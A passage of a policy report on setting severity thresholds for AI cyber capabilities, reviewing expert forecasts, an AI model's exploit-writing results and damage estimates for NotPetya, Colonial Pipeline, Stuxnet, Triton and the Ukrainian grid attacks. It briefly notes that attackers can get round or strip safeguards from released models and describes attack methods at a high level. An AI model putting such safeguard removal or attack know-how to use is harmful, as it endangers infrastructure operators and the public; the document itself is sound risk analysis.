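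Very unlikely outcomes explain part of the problem. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected loss, although Halstead and Righetti think even $150 billion is near the feasible limit. If the true starting figure is about $1 billion a year, a two- to fivefold increase adds $1 billion to $4 billion, which agrees fairly well with the risk model.

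The forecasts also assume a model without safeguards, though leading companies usually release their most capable models with them. Most respondents thought that safeguards and giving defenders the model four months early would both reduce the risk, but they disagreed about how much. Several pointed out that skilled attackers could get round the safeguards or steal the model.

### What Claude Mythos changes

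At the time of the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. The median expert expected models to reach the capability in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster expected it around 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative because of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026.

When Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same flaws, Mythos produced 181 working exploits. It also wrote an exploit that, without any action by the victim, takes full control of computers running FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. That exploit lacks only the reach of an elite exploit, because too few computers run FreeBSD.

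Halstead and Righetti do not think Mythos met the condition in their survey. None of its published exploits had all the required features, and experts with large computing budgets had produced them. Anthropic had initially restricted the model to about 150 vetted organisations. However, Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability, without safeguards, would meet the condition.

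Anthropic's results don't show whether the condition is met, because it concerns what moderately skilled people can achieve with a model's help. To find out, researchers would have to give such people the model for three months and see how many succeed. A company that waited for the result would be taking a considerable risk if the model were already public.

### Two attacks from one leak

Halstead and Righetti estimate about a 13 percent chance of a major destructive worm in any year, based on two such worms between 2009 and 2025. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two attacks. If such worms occur at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in about 65 years to one in about two years.

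The two attacks were also not independent, since both used exploits from the same leak. Counting them as one unusual event may be more accurate, and would halve the estimated rate. The average damage depends even more on a single case, because NotPetya accounts for about $10 billion of the combined $11 billion.

Halstead and Righetti answer mainly that they do not rely on this average. Their risk model breaks the problem into parts that have their own evidence, such as the price of exploits and the behaviour of earlier hackers, and they use the survey as a check. They also present their results only as orders of magnitude. This is a good answer for the capability estimates but less convincing for willingness, where the evidence is still a small sample. Their estimate that the most capable states have about a 3 percent yearly chance of releasing a destructive worm draws on one such attack,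 NotPetya, in 26 years.

### Unreliable records of earlier damage

Including older attacks would enlarge the sample. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer has listed 21 cyberattacks since 1998 that each affected many companies and cost more than $800 million by at least one public estimate. Seventeen were worms, according to Halstead and Righetti, and four of those directly damaged data.

The damage figures are very poor, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. The dataset gives $65 billion for the SoBig worm of 2003, but estimates at a congressional hearing that year ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One of the dataset's sources gives over $1 billion for the Melissa worm, but the worm's creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage.

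Many of the largest early figures come from Mi2g, a security firm that did not publish its method and may have gained customers from alarming numbers. According to Mi2g's data, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of American organisations by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute found growth of only 1.6-fold over the same period. At the survey's growth rate, the damage estimate for 2003 would fall from $120 billion to $4 billion.

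Halstead and Righetti therefore use the dataset only to show how often major worms occurred and who released them. They argue that the trend is still informative because they see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time. Their own comparison of Mi2g with the FBI survey suggests that it did change. If early estimates were more inflated, more of the early worms would have exceeded $800 million, and the later decline would look steeper than it was. The infection counts are better evidence for the decline. Conficker reached about 10 million computers in 2008, and no major worm since has infected nearly as many.

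### Whether the past overstates or understates the danger

Johansmeyer's record can support a more reassuring conclusion. He chose the highest published estimate for each attack, partly to show that even with those estimates, cyber risk is lower than many people argue. Major worms have also become rare. Russia has not released another since NotPetya, perhaps because NotPetya damaged Russian companies too. The criminals behind Conficker never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention.

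Halstead and Righetti reply that worms became rare because the people most willing to release them lost the ability to do so. If AI restores that ability, a decade with few worms is weak evidence about the future. This is the strongest part of their case, but the early worms are an imperfect guide to people's willingness to release destructive ones. Most of them clogged networks or sent spam, and someone who would release a worm like that might not be willing to destroy data on millions of computers.

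The record could also understate the danger, because the attackers in 2017 made mistakes and limited their targets. AI could help future attackers avoid errors such as WannaCry's kill switch, and some might want to cause as much destruction as possible. A novice with an AI model may still make mistakes, but mistakes can also make an attack worse. Much of NotPetya's cost came from its spread to foreign companies, which may have been an accident, and some survey respondents thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage unintentionally.

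The historical average of under $1 billion a year is probably too low for a world in which thousands of people can write elite exploits. But $100 billion would be too high for a typical attack, since it is the cost of a worm that works almost perfectly.

### Counting harm over 6 to 12 months

A developer also has to decide how far into the future to count harm. Halstead and Righetti recommend 6 to 12 months when setting capability thresholds, because a company's safeguards prevent misuse only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. They estimate that models anyone can download are about six months behind the best ones, and users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

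Their other reason is that many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, and each dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computation as it did the year before. Together, these trends would cut the cost of the same performance by a factor of about 3 to 17 in a year. Developers outside the rules could then build a comparable model, and attackers could switch to it.

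The period also roughly matches when defenders are most exposed. AI can help software makers find flaws and write patches, but it does less to get users to install the patches. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 percent of users install a patch for popular software within two weeks to three months, so they expect the danger to be greatest during that time. After 6 to 12 months, defenders should begin to benefit from new software that developers have checked with AI before release.

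Estimating risk over a shorter period lowers the probability of an attack but not its severity. If the chance of a $10 billion worm is 41 percent over a year and the rate is constant, the chance over six months is about 23 percent. The worm would still cost $10 billion, so it would reach the same severity levels.

The argument works best for a company whose competitors will soon release similar models whatever it does. It does not work for the first company to let anyone download a model with this capability, because that company cannot withdraw the copies and its own release makes other companies' safeguards less useful. It would have good reason to count harm for much longer than a year.

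## Colonial Pipeline and the fuel shortage

The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 emptied thousands of filling stations, but the available figures suggest measurable losses only in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike the 2017 worms, it hit a single company and was carried out by criminals rather than a government. Much of the harm came from the company's decision to shut down its own pipeline and from drivers then buying more fuel than they needed.

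### What happened in May 2021

Colonial's pipeline runs about 5,500 miles, from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. It normally carries about 100 million gallons of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel a day, roughly 45 percent of the East Coast's supply, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a June 2021 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The Southeast depends on it most because no refineries between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic produce much transport fuel, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021).

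The attackers were DarkSide, a Russia-linked criminal group. They logged in through a remote-access account that the company no longer meant to use and that needed only a password. They copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and encrypted computers on the business network.

Colonial's chief executive gave a timeline of the shutdown in written evidence (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). An employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May and told the control room supervisor, who ordered the pipeline to be shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had finished by 6:10. The whole system had been down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium.

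Blount decided that evening to negotiate. The next day Colonial paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, for a decryption tool that worked imperfectly. A month later the company was still bringing seven finance systems back online. Investigators recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins in June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. That was 85 percent of the coins, but they were worth only about half of what Colonial had paid because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

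Colonial began restarting its lines on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after stopping them, and announced the next day that the entire system was running again. Fuel moves through the pipeline at about five miles an hour, so a shipment takes more than eight days to travel 1,000 miles. Some places therefore had to rely on stored fuel for several days after the restart.

### Stations without fuel

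By Tuesday 11 May, more than 1,000 stations in the Southeast had run out of fuel. Analysts mainly blamed unwarranted panic buying, Bussewitz, Amy and Calvan (2021) reported for the Associated Press. On 14 May, about 70 percent of stations in North Carolina and around half of those in Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia had no fuel, according to BOE Report (2021). The number of stations without fuel nationwide peaked at more than 16,000, about 11 percent of all American stations. On 16 May, four days after the pipeline restarted, 12,405 stations were still without fuel, according to figures from the price-tracking company GasBuddy reported by Hart Energy.

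Spending data support the analysts' explanation. Gerber and Meyer (2026) found in *What spending data tells us about cyberattacks* that fuel spending per Mastercard rose 17 percent in the affected states and 5 percent elsewhere. Gasoline consumption also surged in southern Florida, which gets all its fuel by barge and ship rather than by pipeline, according to OPIS's *Beyond Mid-May Motor Fuel Madness* (2021).

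A calculation by OPIS, which tracks fuel prices, shows why panic buying empties stations so quickly. The United States has about 280 million gasoline cars and light trucks. If drivers added 15 gallons to each one at once, they would take 4.2 billion gallons, about 11 days of national supply. The country had more than 26 days' supply in storage, but much of it was at refineries or stuck in the pipeline system.

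An expert quoted in Inverse's *The real reason why there was a gas shortage this week* thought that stocks could cover an outage of less than seven days if nobody panicked, and Colonial's outage was shorter than that. But supply was already tight. Gasoline stocks in the southern part of the East Coast were 9 percent below their five-year average a week before the attack, and thousands of tanker-truck drivers had left the job during the pandemic. Panic buying was probably the largest cause of the empty stations, but it might have done less damage in a better-supplied year.

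### What drivers paid

The best evidence on prices is an article in *Economics Letters* by the economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria, which uses daily gasoline prices by city. Prices would have risen anyway because Americans were driving more as the pandemic eased, so the article uses an unaffected comparison group, as the study of NotPetya's indirect losses did.

The shutdown raised average prices in affected areas by only 4 cents a gallon, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). Prices hardly rose until the end of the outage, and the increase persisted after the pipeline reopened. News reports made the effect seem larger. PBS NewsHour's *Average US price of gas jumps 8 cents per gallon to $3.10* (2021) covered a national rise twice as large, but the analyst it cited also blamed the price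 of corn, which is used to make the ethanol that refiners blend with gasoline.

Multiplying 4 cents by the amount of fuel sold gives an order of magnitude for the cost to buyers. The right amount is debatable because the price rise affected all gasoline in the area, not just Colonial's, so the table uses three amounts. The 30-day duration of the effect is an assumption.

| Fuel assumed to cost 4 cents more | Gallons a day | Extra cost over 30 days | Time to reach $1 billion |
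|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Colonial carries | 100 million | $120 million | 250 days |
| All fuel used on the East Coast | About 220 million | About $270 million | About 110 days |
| All US gasoline at the 2021 summer peak | About 380 million | About $460 million | About 65 days |

The second row assumes that Colonial's 100 million gallons are 45 percent of the total. The third uses a forecast from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *More gasoline expected to be consumed this summer than last* (2021). Its result is far too high because most of the country does not depend on the pipeline. The cost for a single state is modest. Alabama reported 290 million gallons of gasoline in May 2021, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Monthly Gasoline/Gasohol Reported by States 2021* (2022), so a month at the higher price would have cost its drivers about $12 million.

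### What the price estimate misses

Most of the extra money drivers paid went to fuel sellers, so it was not a net loss to the economy. The price estimate also leaves out the worst part for drivers, which was queuing for fuel or not finding any.

A British case shows how large that omission can be. In September 2021 the press published leaked notes from a government meeting about fuel deliveries, and drivers rushed to fill up although there was no immediate supply problem. *Consumer Welfare and Misallocation in Panic Buying of Gasoline* (Hofmann and Reinmuth, 2025) found that prices hardly moved while waits reached 30 minutes and some stations ran dry. A study of prices alone would have found almost no harm. Hofmann and Reinmuth instead estimated how much drivers valued being able to use their cars, and concluded that most of the loss arose because drivers who filled up early crowded out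 others whose tanks were emptier. If drivers were too pessimistic about new deliveries, their total benefit from fuel was 20 to 25 percent lower than under the best possible allocation.

Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for Colonial. The pipeline supplies more than 50 million people, so the total would reach $1 billion if each lost, on average, the equivalent of $20 in time, missed work or cancelled trips. An average that high is possible but seems unlikely, because the Northeast had other sources of fuel and many drivers did not need to fill up that week.

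The one published figure for overall losses is hard to interpret because its source doesn't specify whose losses it covers. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, cites industry estimates of more than $25 million a day, which would come to about $140 million for the whole outage. If these estimates refer to lost profit, Colonial itself can account for only a small part of them. The company paid its owners $670 million in 2018, more than it earned that year, so its profit averaged less than $2 million a day.

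Officials do not seem to have linked any deaths to the shutdown. Blount told senators that people had filled garbage bags with gasoline and fought in queues, and that he had worried first about fuel for ambulances and other emergency services.

On these figures, Colonial falls short of every numerical severity level in current laws and company frameworks. It would probably also have missed the $500 million threshold for attacks on critical infrastructure in SB 1047, the bill vetoed in California. SB 53 would exclude most of the loss in any case, because higher gasoline prices are not property damage. The thresholds without numbers are easier to reach. Colonial fits Microsoft's description of "highly disruptive" attacks on critical infrastructure well. The EU Code of Practice refers to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, but the Colonial attackers used an unsophisticated method, logging in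 with a password.

### Why people still cite it

An accidental leak on the same pipeline in 2016 may have raised prices more than the 2021 attack did, though few people treat the leak as a benchmark for catastrophe. After the leak closed Colonial's gasoline line, prices in Georgia rose by more than 30 cents a gallon, Hart Energy reported. That figure covers one state and does not separate out other causes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4 cents. But wholesale markets also reacted less in 2021 than in 2016, partly because of a global oversupply of fuel, according to Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage*.

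The leak's effect on prices cannot explain the government response to the attack. Good Morning America (2021) reported that the governors of North Carolina and Virginia declared states of emergency, and that Georgia's governor suspended the state's gasoline tax and its weight limits for fuel trucks. Federal regulators relaxed limits on truckers' driving hours in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The White House convened a group of agencies to keep fuel moving. At the hearing, Senator Rob Portman called attacks on critical infrastructure "attacks on our country itself".

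This reaction had little to do with the number of direct victims. According to the Congressional Research Service, the attack affected only one company, so the government did not set up the special coordination group it had used after the SolarWinds hack, which breached many organisations. The Energy Department led the response instead, because fuel supplies were at risk.

The attack also changed policy. Power companies already had to meet cybersecurity standards, but two federal energy regulators pointed out that nothing comparable applied to the country's nearly 3 million miles of pipelines, according to the National Security Archive (2021). In late May the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline as well as airport security, issued its first binding directive for pipeline companies. It required them to report attacks to the federal cybersecurity agency, appoint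 a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their defences with the TSA's recommendations.

The directive did not yet require specific protections, such as a second login check. Colonial had earlier postponed a voluntary TSA review, citing the pandemic and an office move. But Blount doubted the review would have found the forgotten account.

These measures make sense even if the attack cost only $200 million, because it showed that one weak password could lead to the closure of a pipeline serving 50 million people, and the next outage might last longer. The case is strong evidence of exposure, but it is a weak measure of how much damage counts as catastrophic because officials were reacting partly to what might have happened.

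### Who caused the shortage

By the time of the hearing, the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that DarkSide reached the pipeline's control systems, unlike the attackers who cut off power in Ukraine. The supervisor who stopped the flow could not have known that. Blount said the shutdown was worthwhile even if there was only a "one percent chance" that someone had compromised the controls. For that to be literally true, an attack on the controls would have had to cost at least 100 times as much as the shutdown, or $12 billion if the shutdown cost $120 million. Blount was surely not offering a calculation, but it is reasonable to stop a fuel pipeline while engineers find out who controls it.

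Colonial shut the pipeline down as a precaution, but that only partly explains why it stayed closed. The company ran a few short sections by hand and considered running the whole pipeline that way. Its operations team decided that repairing the encrypted business systems would be quicker, and Blount said the company needed some of those systems to restart safely. The ransomware therefore directly prolonged the outage, even though it never reached the pipeline's control systems.

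A severity estimate should include the losses from a precautionary shutdown like this one. British auditors did the same with WannaCry when they counted hospital trusts that had switched off their own systems to avoid infection. Leaving such losses out would understate the harm of an attack whenever the victim acted prudently. The estimate should also include harm that resulted from the pipeline company's poor login security or from drivers hoarding gasoline, because a severity level is for judging how bad an outcome would be, and that depends on what victims and the public actually do. Including this harm need not be unfair to an AI developer, since courts can decide separately who should pay for it.

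Panic buying is harder to predict than a precautionary shutdown. It depends on news coverage, stocks and the time of year, and the British shortage shows that it can happen without any attack. The estimate should therefore assign it a probability. Senator Gary Peters told Blount that Colonial was one of hundreds of ransomware victims in critical infrastructure that year, and very few of the others caused queues in several states. A developer who assumed Colonial's losses for every such attack would greatly overestimate the total.

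### How much to assign to a model

Anterola and colleagues' formula counts only what an AI model adds to the expected loss, so an estimate that includes the shutdown and the panic does not need to be divided among the hackers, the company, the drivers and the model. If an attack like this costs $300 million, and a model raises a gang's yearly chance of carrying one out from 10 to 15 percent, the model adds 5 percent of $300 million, or $15 million a year. Reducing the $300 million first because the drivers were partly to blame would understate the model's effect.

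A model that finds zero-day flaws might have added almost nothing to the actual attack, because DarkSide already had working ransomware and got in with a password. A model that could search thousands of companies for forgotten accounts and break into many of them at once would be more dangerous, even if it never wrote a new exploit. It would give criminals many more chances to hit a company whose shutdown the public would notice.

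## Stuxnet and physical sabotage

Stuxnet probably took more skill than any other attack that people use as a reference point for severity, but the damage was modest. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, which were probably worth far less than $1 billion, and it caused no known deaths. The case is useful for judging how capable an attacker can be, but it is little help in deciding how much harm is catastrophic.

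### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas fast enough to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak in late 2009, arranged in groups of 164. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, so the Stuxnet worm probably arrived on a removable drive.

According to *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018), Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits and two compromised digital certificates, which normally show that software comes from a trusted maker. It then searched for particular equipment, changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors, and fed the control system false data so that operators saw normal readings.

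In the attack sequence that researchers understood best, Stuxnet sped up the centrifuge motors for 15 minutes, towards the speed at which the aluminium rotors would fly apart. It then waited about 27 days before slowing them down for 50 minutes. Natanz's centrifuges often broke anyway, so staff could easily have mistaken the damage for ordinary failures.

### Whether it destroyed 1,000 centrifuges

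The usual figure of about 1,000 centrifuges comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. They called their assessment preliminary.

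The evidence for a loss of 1,000 centrifuges came from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant. These reports give the number of centrifuges running or connected, but not the number broken. By early 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant, a total of 1,804 machines. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year, which would be about 870 at the plant's peak. A loss of 1,000 is not much more than that, but it happened within a few months.

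Stuxnet's code is good evidence that Natanz was the target. It listed a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly that of Iran's centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the two brands of motor controller that the worm checked for. They also considered whether badly made parts had caused the centrifuge failures, though this would not explain why the machines had worked for so long first.

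Some later accounts leave out these doubts. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2025), for example, presents damage to nearly 1,000 centrifuges as fact. Ralph Langner, a German security expert who analysed the worm in detail, was more careful. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) points out that outsiders do not know how many of the plant's controllers the worm infected, and that the problems at Natanz could in theory have had another cause.

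Iran's president said in 2010 that malicious software had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", so the attack very likely did some damage. A reasonable estimate is 1,000 damaged centrifuges. The true figure could be lower if some machines failed for other reasons, or higher if Iran quickly replaced broken machines elsewhere in the plant.

### How long it delayed enrichment

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's suspected weapons programme vary widely. American officials claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, according to an Inquiries Journal article titled *Stuxnet*. The political scientist Rebecca Slayton puts it at less than three months in a 2017 policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*.

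The political scientist Jon Lindsay thought that Stuxnet had at best caused a "temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*). Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran on balance. It could have done so if the attack made Iran more determined to enrich uranium and improve its defences, as Slayton thinks it probably did.

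Iran's production figures suggest that Stuxnet delayed enrichment only briefly. Output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when most of the damage seems to have occurred. The stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, so three months of production averaged about 370 kilograms.

Output might have grown faster without the worm, so the growth does not prove that the worm had no effect. Albright and colleagues noted that the centrifuges were producing far less than their design allowed, and that for months after the damage Iran needed more uranium gas to make the same amount of enriched uranium. But a two-year setback is hard to reconcile with rising output. The officials who claimed a setback of that length worked for one of the governments behind the attack and had a reason to describe it as a success.

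### What it cost each side

*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) uses Stuxnet to test the common belief that attacking computers is cheaper than defending them. It estimates that the Stuxnet attack probably cost more than the defense.

| | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States and Israel | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Skilled labour dominates, and gathering intelligence is the largest expense |
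| Cost to Iran of defending itself | Tens of millions of dollars | Skilled labour dominates, including the staff who manage and protect computers |
| Value of Iran's nuclear programme to each side | About $10 billion a year | Each side's willingness to give up revenue shows how much the programme matters to it |

The attackers needed to know how the centrifuges worked and which settings the plant used. Engineers often share such knowledge only in person, so stealing files is not enough. Slayton therefore assumes that the attackers relied on human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks. This assumption fits a later report by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that a Dutch agent helped get the malware into Iran's nuclear facilities.

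Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) reports that the same newspaper put the development cost at $1 billion. Langner had thought that Stuxnet would have used only a small part of the up to $400 million that the US Congress approved in 2007 for covert operations against Iran's nuclear programme. Slayton describes the estimates in the table as accurate only to an order of magnitude, because attackers rarely reveal their failed attempts and false starts.

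Brandon Valeriano, a political scientist who reviewed Slayton's article, agreed that serious attacks are difficult but objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier (Valeriano 2017, in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*). Slayton replied that people study unusual events such as Chernobyl because they want to avoid repeating them. An outlier can show what the most capable attackers can do, but it is a bad basis for estimating what a typical attack costs.

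None of these figures measures the harm that Stuxnet caused. The attackers' spending is not a loss to the victim, so a development cost of $1 billion would not put the attack at the $1 billion severity level in California's SB 53. Destroying 1,000 centrifuges would reach that level only if each were worth $1 million. At that price, normal breakage could have cost Iran almost $900 million a year, which is hard to believe.

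The total could exceed $1 billion only if it included the value of lost time. If a year of the programme was worth $10 billion to Iran, a complete three-month stoppage would have cost $2.5 billion. But the plant kept producing, and SB 53 covers damage to property, not delay. The United States and Israel also regarded the delay as a benefit, so its value depends on whose interests the analyst counts.

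### Why skill and severity differ

Stuxnet belongs near the top of any scale of attacker skill. Its makers found several unknown flaws, understood rare industrial equipment and reached a closely guarded plant with no internet connection. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) gives Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack rather than causing more damage. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* notes that the attackers were not aiming for catastrophic failure, which would have been easier to cause. A cruder attack might have destroyed more centrifuges before Iran discovered it.

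Unskilled attackers can also cause widespread disruption. In October 2016, someone used the Mirai malware to take over tens of thousands of household devices, such as digital cameras, and flood the internet company Dyn with traffic, which disrupted service for thousands of companies in Europe and the United States. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars et al., 2018), the political scientist Nina Kollars contrasts this unsophisticated attack with Stuxnet and questions whether sophistication is the right way to decide which attackers matter most.

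Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm separates the chance that an attack succeeds from the harm each success causes. An attacker's skill mainly affects the chance of success, while the harm depends more on the target and what the attacker intends to do to it.

Thresholds worded in terms of skill do not take the amount of damage into account. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. If a model were told to slow enrichment at a well-defended plant and did by itself everything that Stuxnet's makers did, it would meet that description whether it broke 1,000 centrifuges or ten. In either case, the damage would be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI's framework gives as an example of severe harm.

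A model that helped criminals repeat NotPetya might contribute to a far larger loss than Stuxnet caused without coming close to OpenAI's Critical level. A company that treated Stuxnet as the standard for dangerous ability would therefore also need a lower threshold, such as OpenAI's High.

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) concluded from Stuxnet that cyber attacks are harder than many people assume, because flaws are difficult to turn into a working weapon, and that such weapons slightly favour strong states over weak ones. An AI model could reduce some of this difficulty by doing work that now requires skilled programmers and engineers, but it would have more trouble replacing a spy who knows the plant. A developer concerned about physical sabotage should therefore test what a model knows about industrial processes, as well as whether it can find zero-day flaws.

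### Triton and the danger to life

The best argument for thresholds based on skill is that the next target may be more dangerous than a centrifuge hall. Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage equipment quietly, but someone with the same ability could attack a chemical plant and try to cause an explosion or a toxic leak. An accidental gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Van Dine (2017) makes a similar argument in *After Stuxnet* about nuclear sites, some of which have weaker security than Natanz and could do much more harm if they failed.

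In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a system is separate from the computers that normally run a plant, and it shuts equipment down when conditions such as pressure or temperature become dangerous. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), the attackers tried to disable the system and failed only by luck. The security company FireEye later linked the operation to a Russian state research institute.

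Triton disrupted the plant's operations but caused no known deaths, injuries, explosions or toxic leaks. It is therefore evidence of what some attackers are willing to attempt and how far they can get into a dangerous plant. Nayak and colleagues count it as serious because of the harm it could have done. Disabling a safety system can turn an ordinary fault into a disaster with many casualties.

Disabling the safety system could have killed someone only if a fault also occurred that the system would otherwise have stopped. Suppose a plant has one such emergency every ten years on average. If attackers disable the safety system for a month, the chance of an emergency during that month is a little under 1 percent. They could raise this chance by causing the fault themselves, but they would need to control the plant's ordinary equipment and understand well how it can fail. Other protections,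 such as mechanical relief valves and alert staff, might still prevent an accident.

Triton makes a deadly attack more plausible but provides no death toll to use as a severity anchor. That number has to come from other sources, such as industrial accident records or a study of how many people live near a particular plant. SB 53 applies to foreseeable risks, so a developer could reasonably plan for an attack that kills more than 50 people even though neither Stuxnet nor Triton is known to have killed anyone.

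A hacking test cannot show whether a model's user will attack a centrifuge hall or a chemical plant, which is a good reason to base the capability threshold on the model's skill. But the developer should then estimate how likely users are to attack a dangerous target and how many people such an attack would kill.

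## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine at least three times, but none of the outages with a publicly known length lasted more than about six hours. The largest, in December 2015, probably cost tens of millions of dollars at most. The attacks prove that hackers can turn off the power remotely, but the best evidence of how much harm a blackout can do comes from long accidental ones.

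| Attack | Target | Power lost | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three regional electricity companies | About 225,000 customers | Three to six hours |
| December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | About 203 megawatts | About an hour |
| April 2022 | High-voltage substations | Ukraine said it stopped the attack | Not applicable |
| October 2022 | A substation at an unnamed facility | Not published | Not published |
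| December 2025 (Poland) | At least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants | One plant's turbine shut down | Described only as "short-term" |

### December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three companies that distribute electricity in different parts of Ukraine, striking all three within 30 minutes. At one company, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours. The main public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre. It describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages.

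The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives slightly higher figures, with more than 230,000 residents affected and outages of up to six hours. A customer is usually a household or business, so the number of people who lost power was probably well above 230,000.

The attackers got in by emailing infected documents to office staff. They stole passwords, logged in to the control networks remotely, and opened circuit breakers with the companies' own software. SANS and E-ISAC found no exploit code in the attack, and judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their long study of the three networks.

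The attackers also tried to delay the repairs. They erased computers and disabled devices that pass commands to the substations, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team. They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

### The dispute over December 2016

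Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, the second attack hit a substation that supplies Kyiv. This time malware opened the breakers by itself. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the grid operator, Ukrenergo, reported a loss of 144.9 megawatts in the city and 58 megawatts in the surrounding region, and said normal operation resumed an hour later.

UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) states that a fifth of Kyiv's citizens lost power. Ukrenergo's figure was a fifth of the city's electricity consumption at that hour, which may not correspond to a fifth of its citizens.

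*Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done. Dragos, an American industrial security company, argues that the outage was only the first step towards physical destruction. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when current or voltage becomes dangerous. If this had worked, Ukrenergo's staff would have switched the lines back on without knowing that the protection was gone, and an overload could then have damaged the station. The attempt failed because of errors in the malware.

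In *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, an article reprinted by the Information Professionals Association, Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, said the attackers wanted "to do more than turn the lights off for a few hours". The order of the steps supports this view, because it is hard to see another reason to disable the relays on lines that were already off. How much damage would have followed is much less certain. Something would still have had to go wrong when the power returned, and the attack affected only one substation.

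### Attacks during the full-scale war

In April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried to use a new version of the 2016 malware. Ukraine's cyber response team and the security company ESET announced that defenders had stopped it. A Ukrainian deputy energy minister said that about 2 million people would otherwise have lost power. That number is an official's estimate of what a failed attack would have done, so it is weaker evidence than the 2015 count.

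The next known outage began on 10 October 2022, as Russia launched a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. The security company Mandiant reported in 2023 that Russian military hackers had caused the outage by opening breakers at a substation. It did not publish the location, the number of customers affected or the length of the outage, so outsiders cannot estimate the cost. Mandiant estimated that the attackers might have developed the industrial part of the operation in as little as two months.

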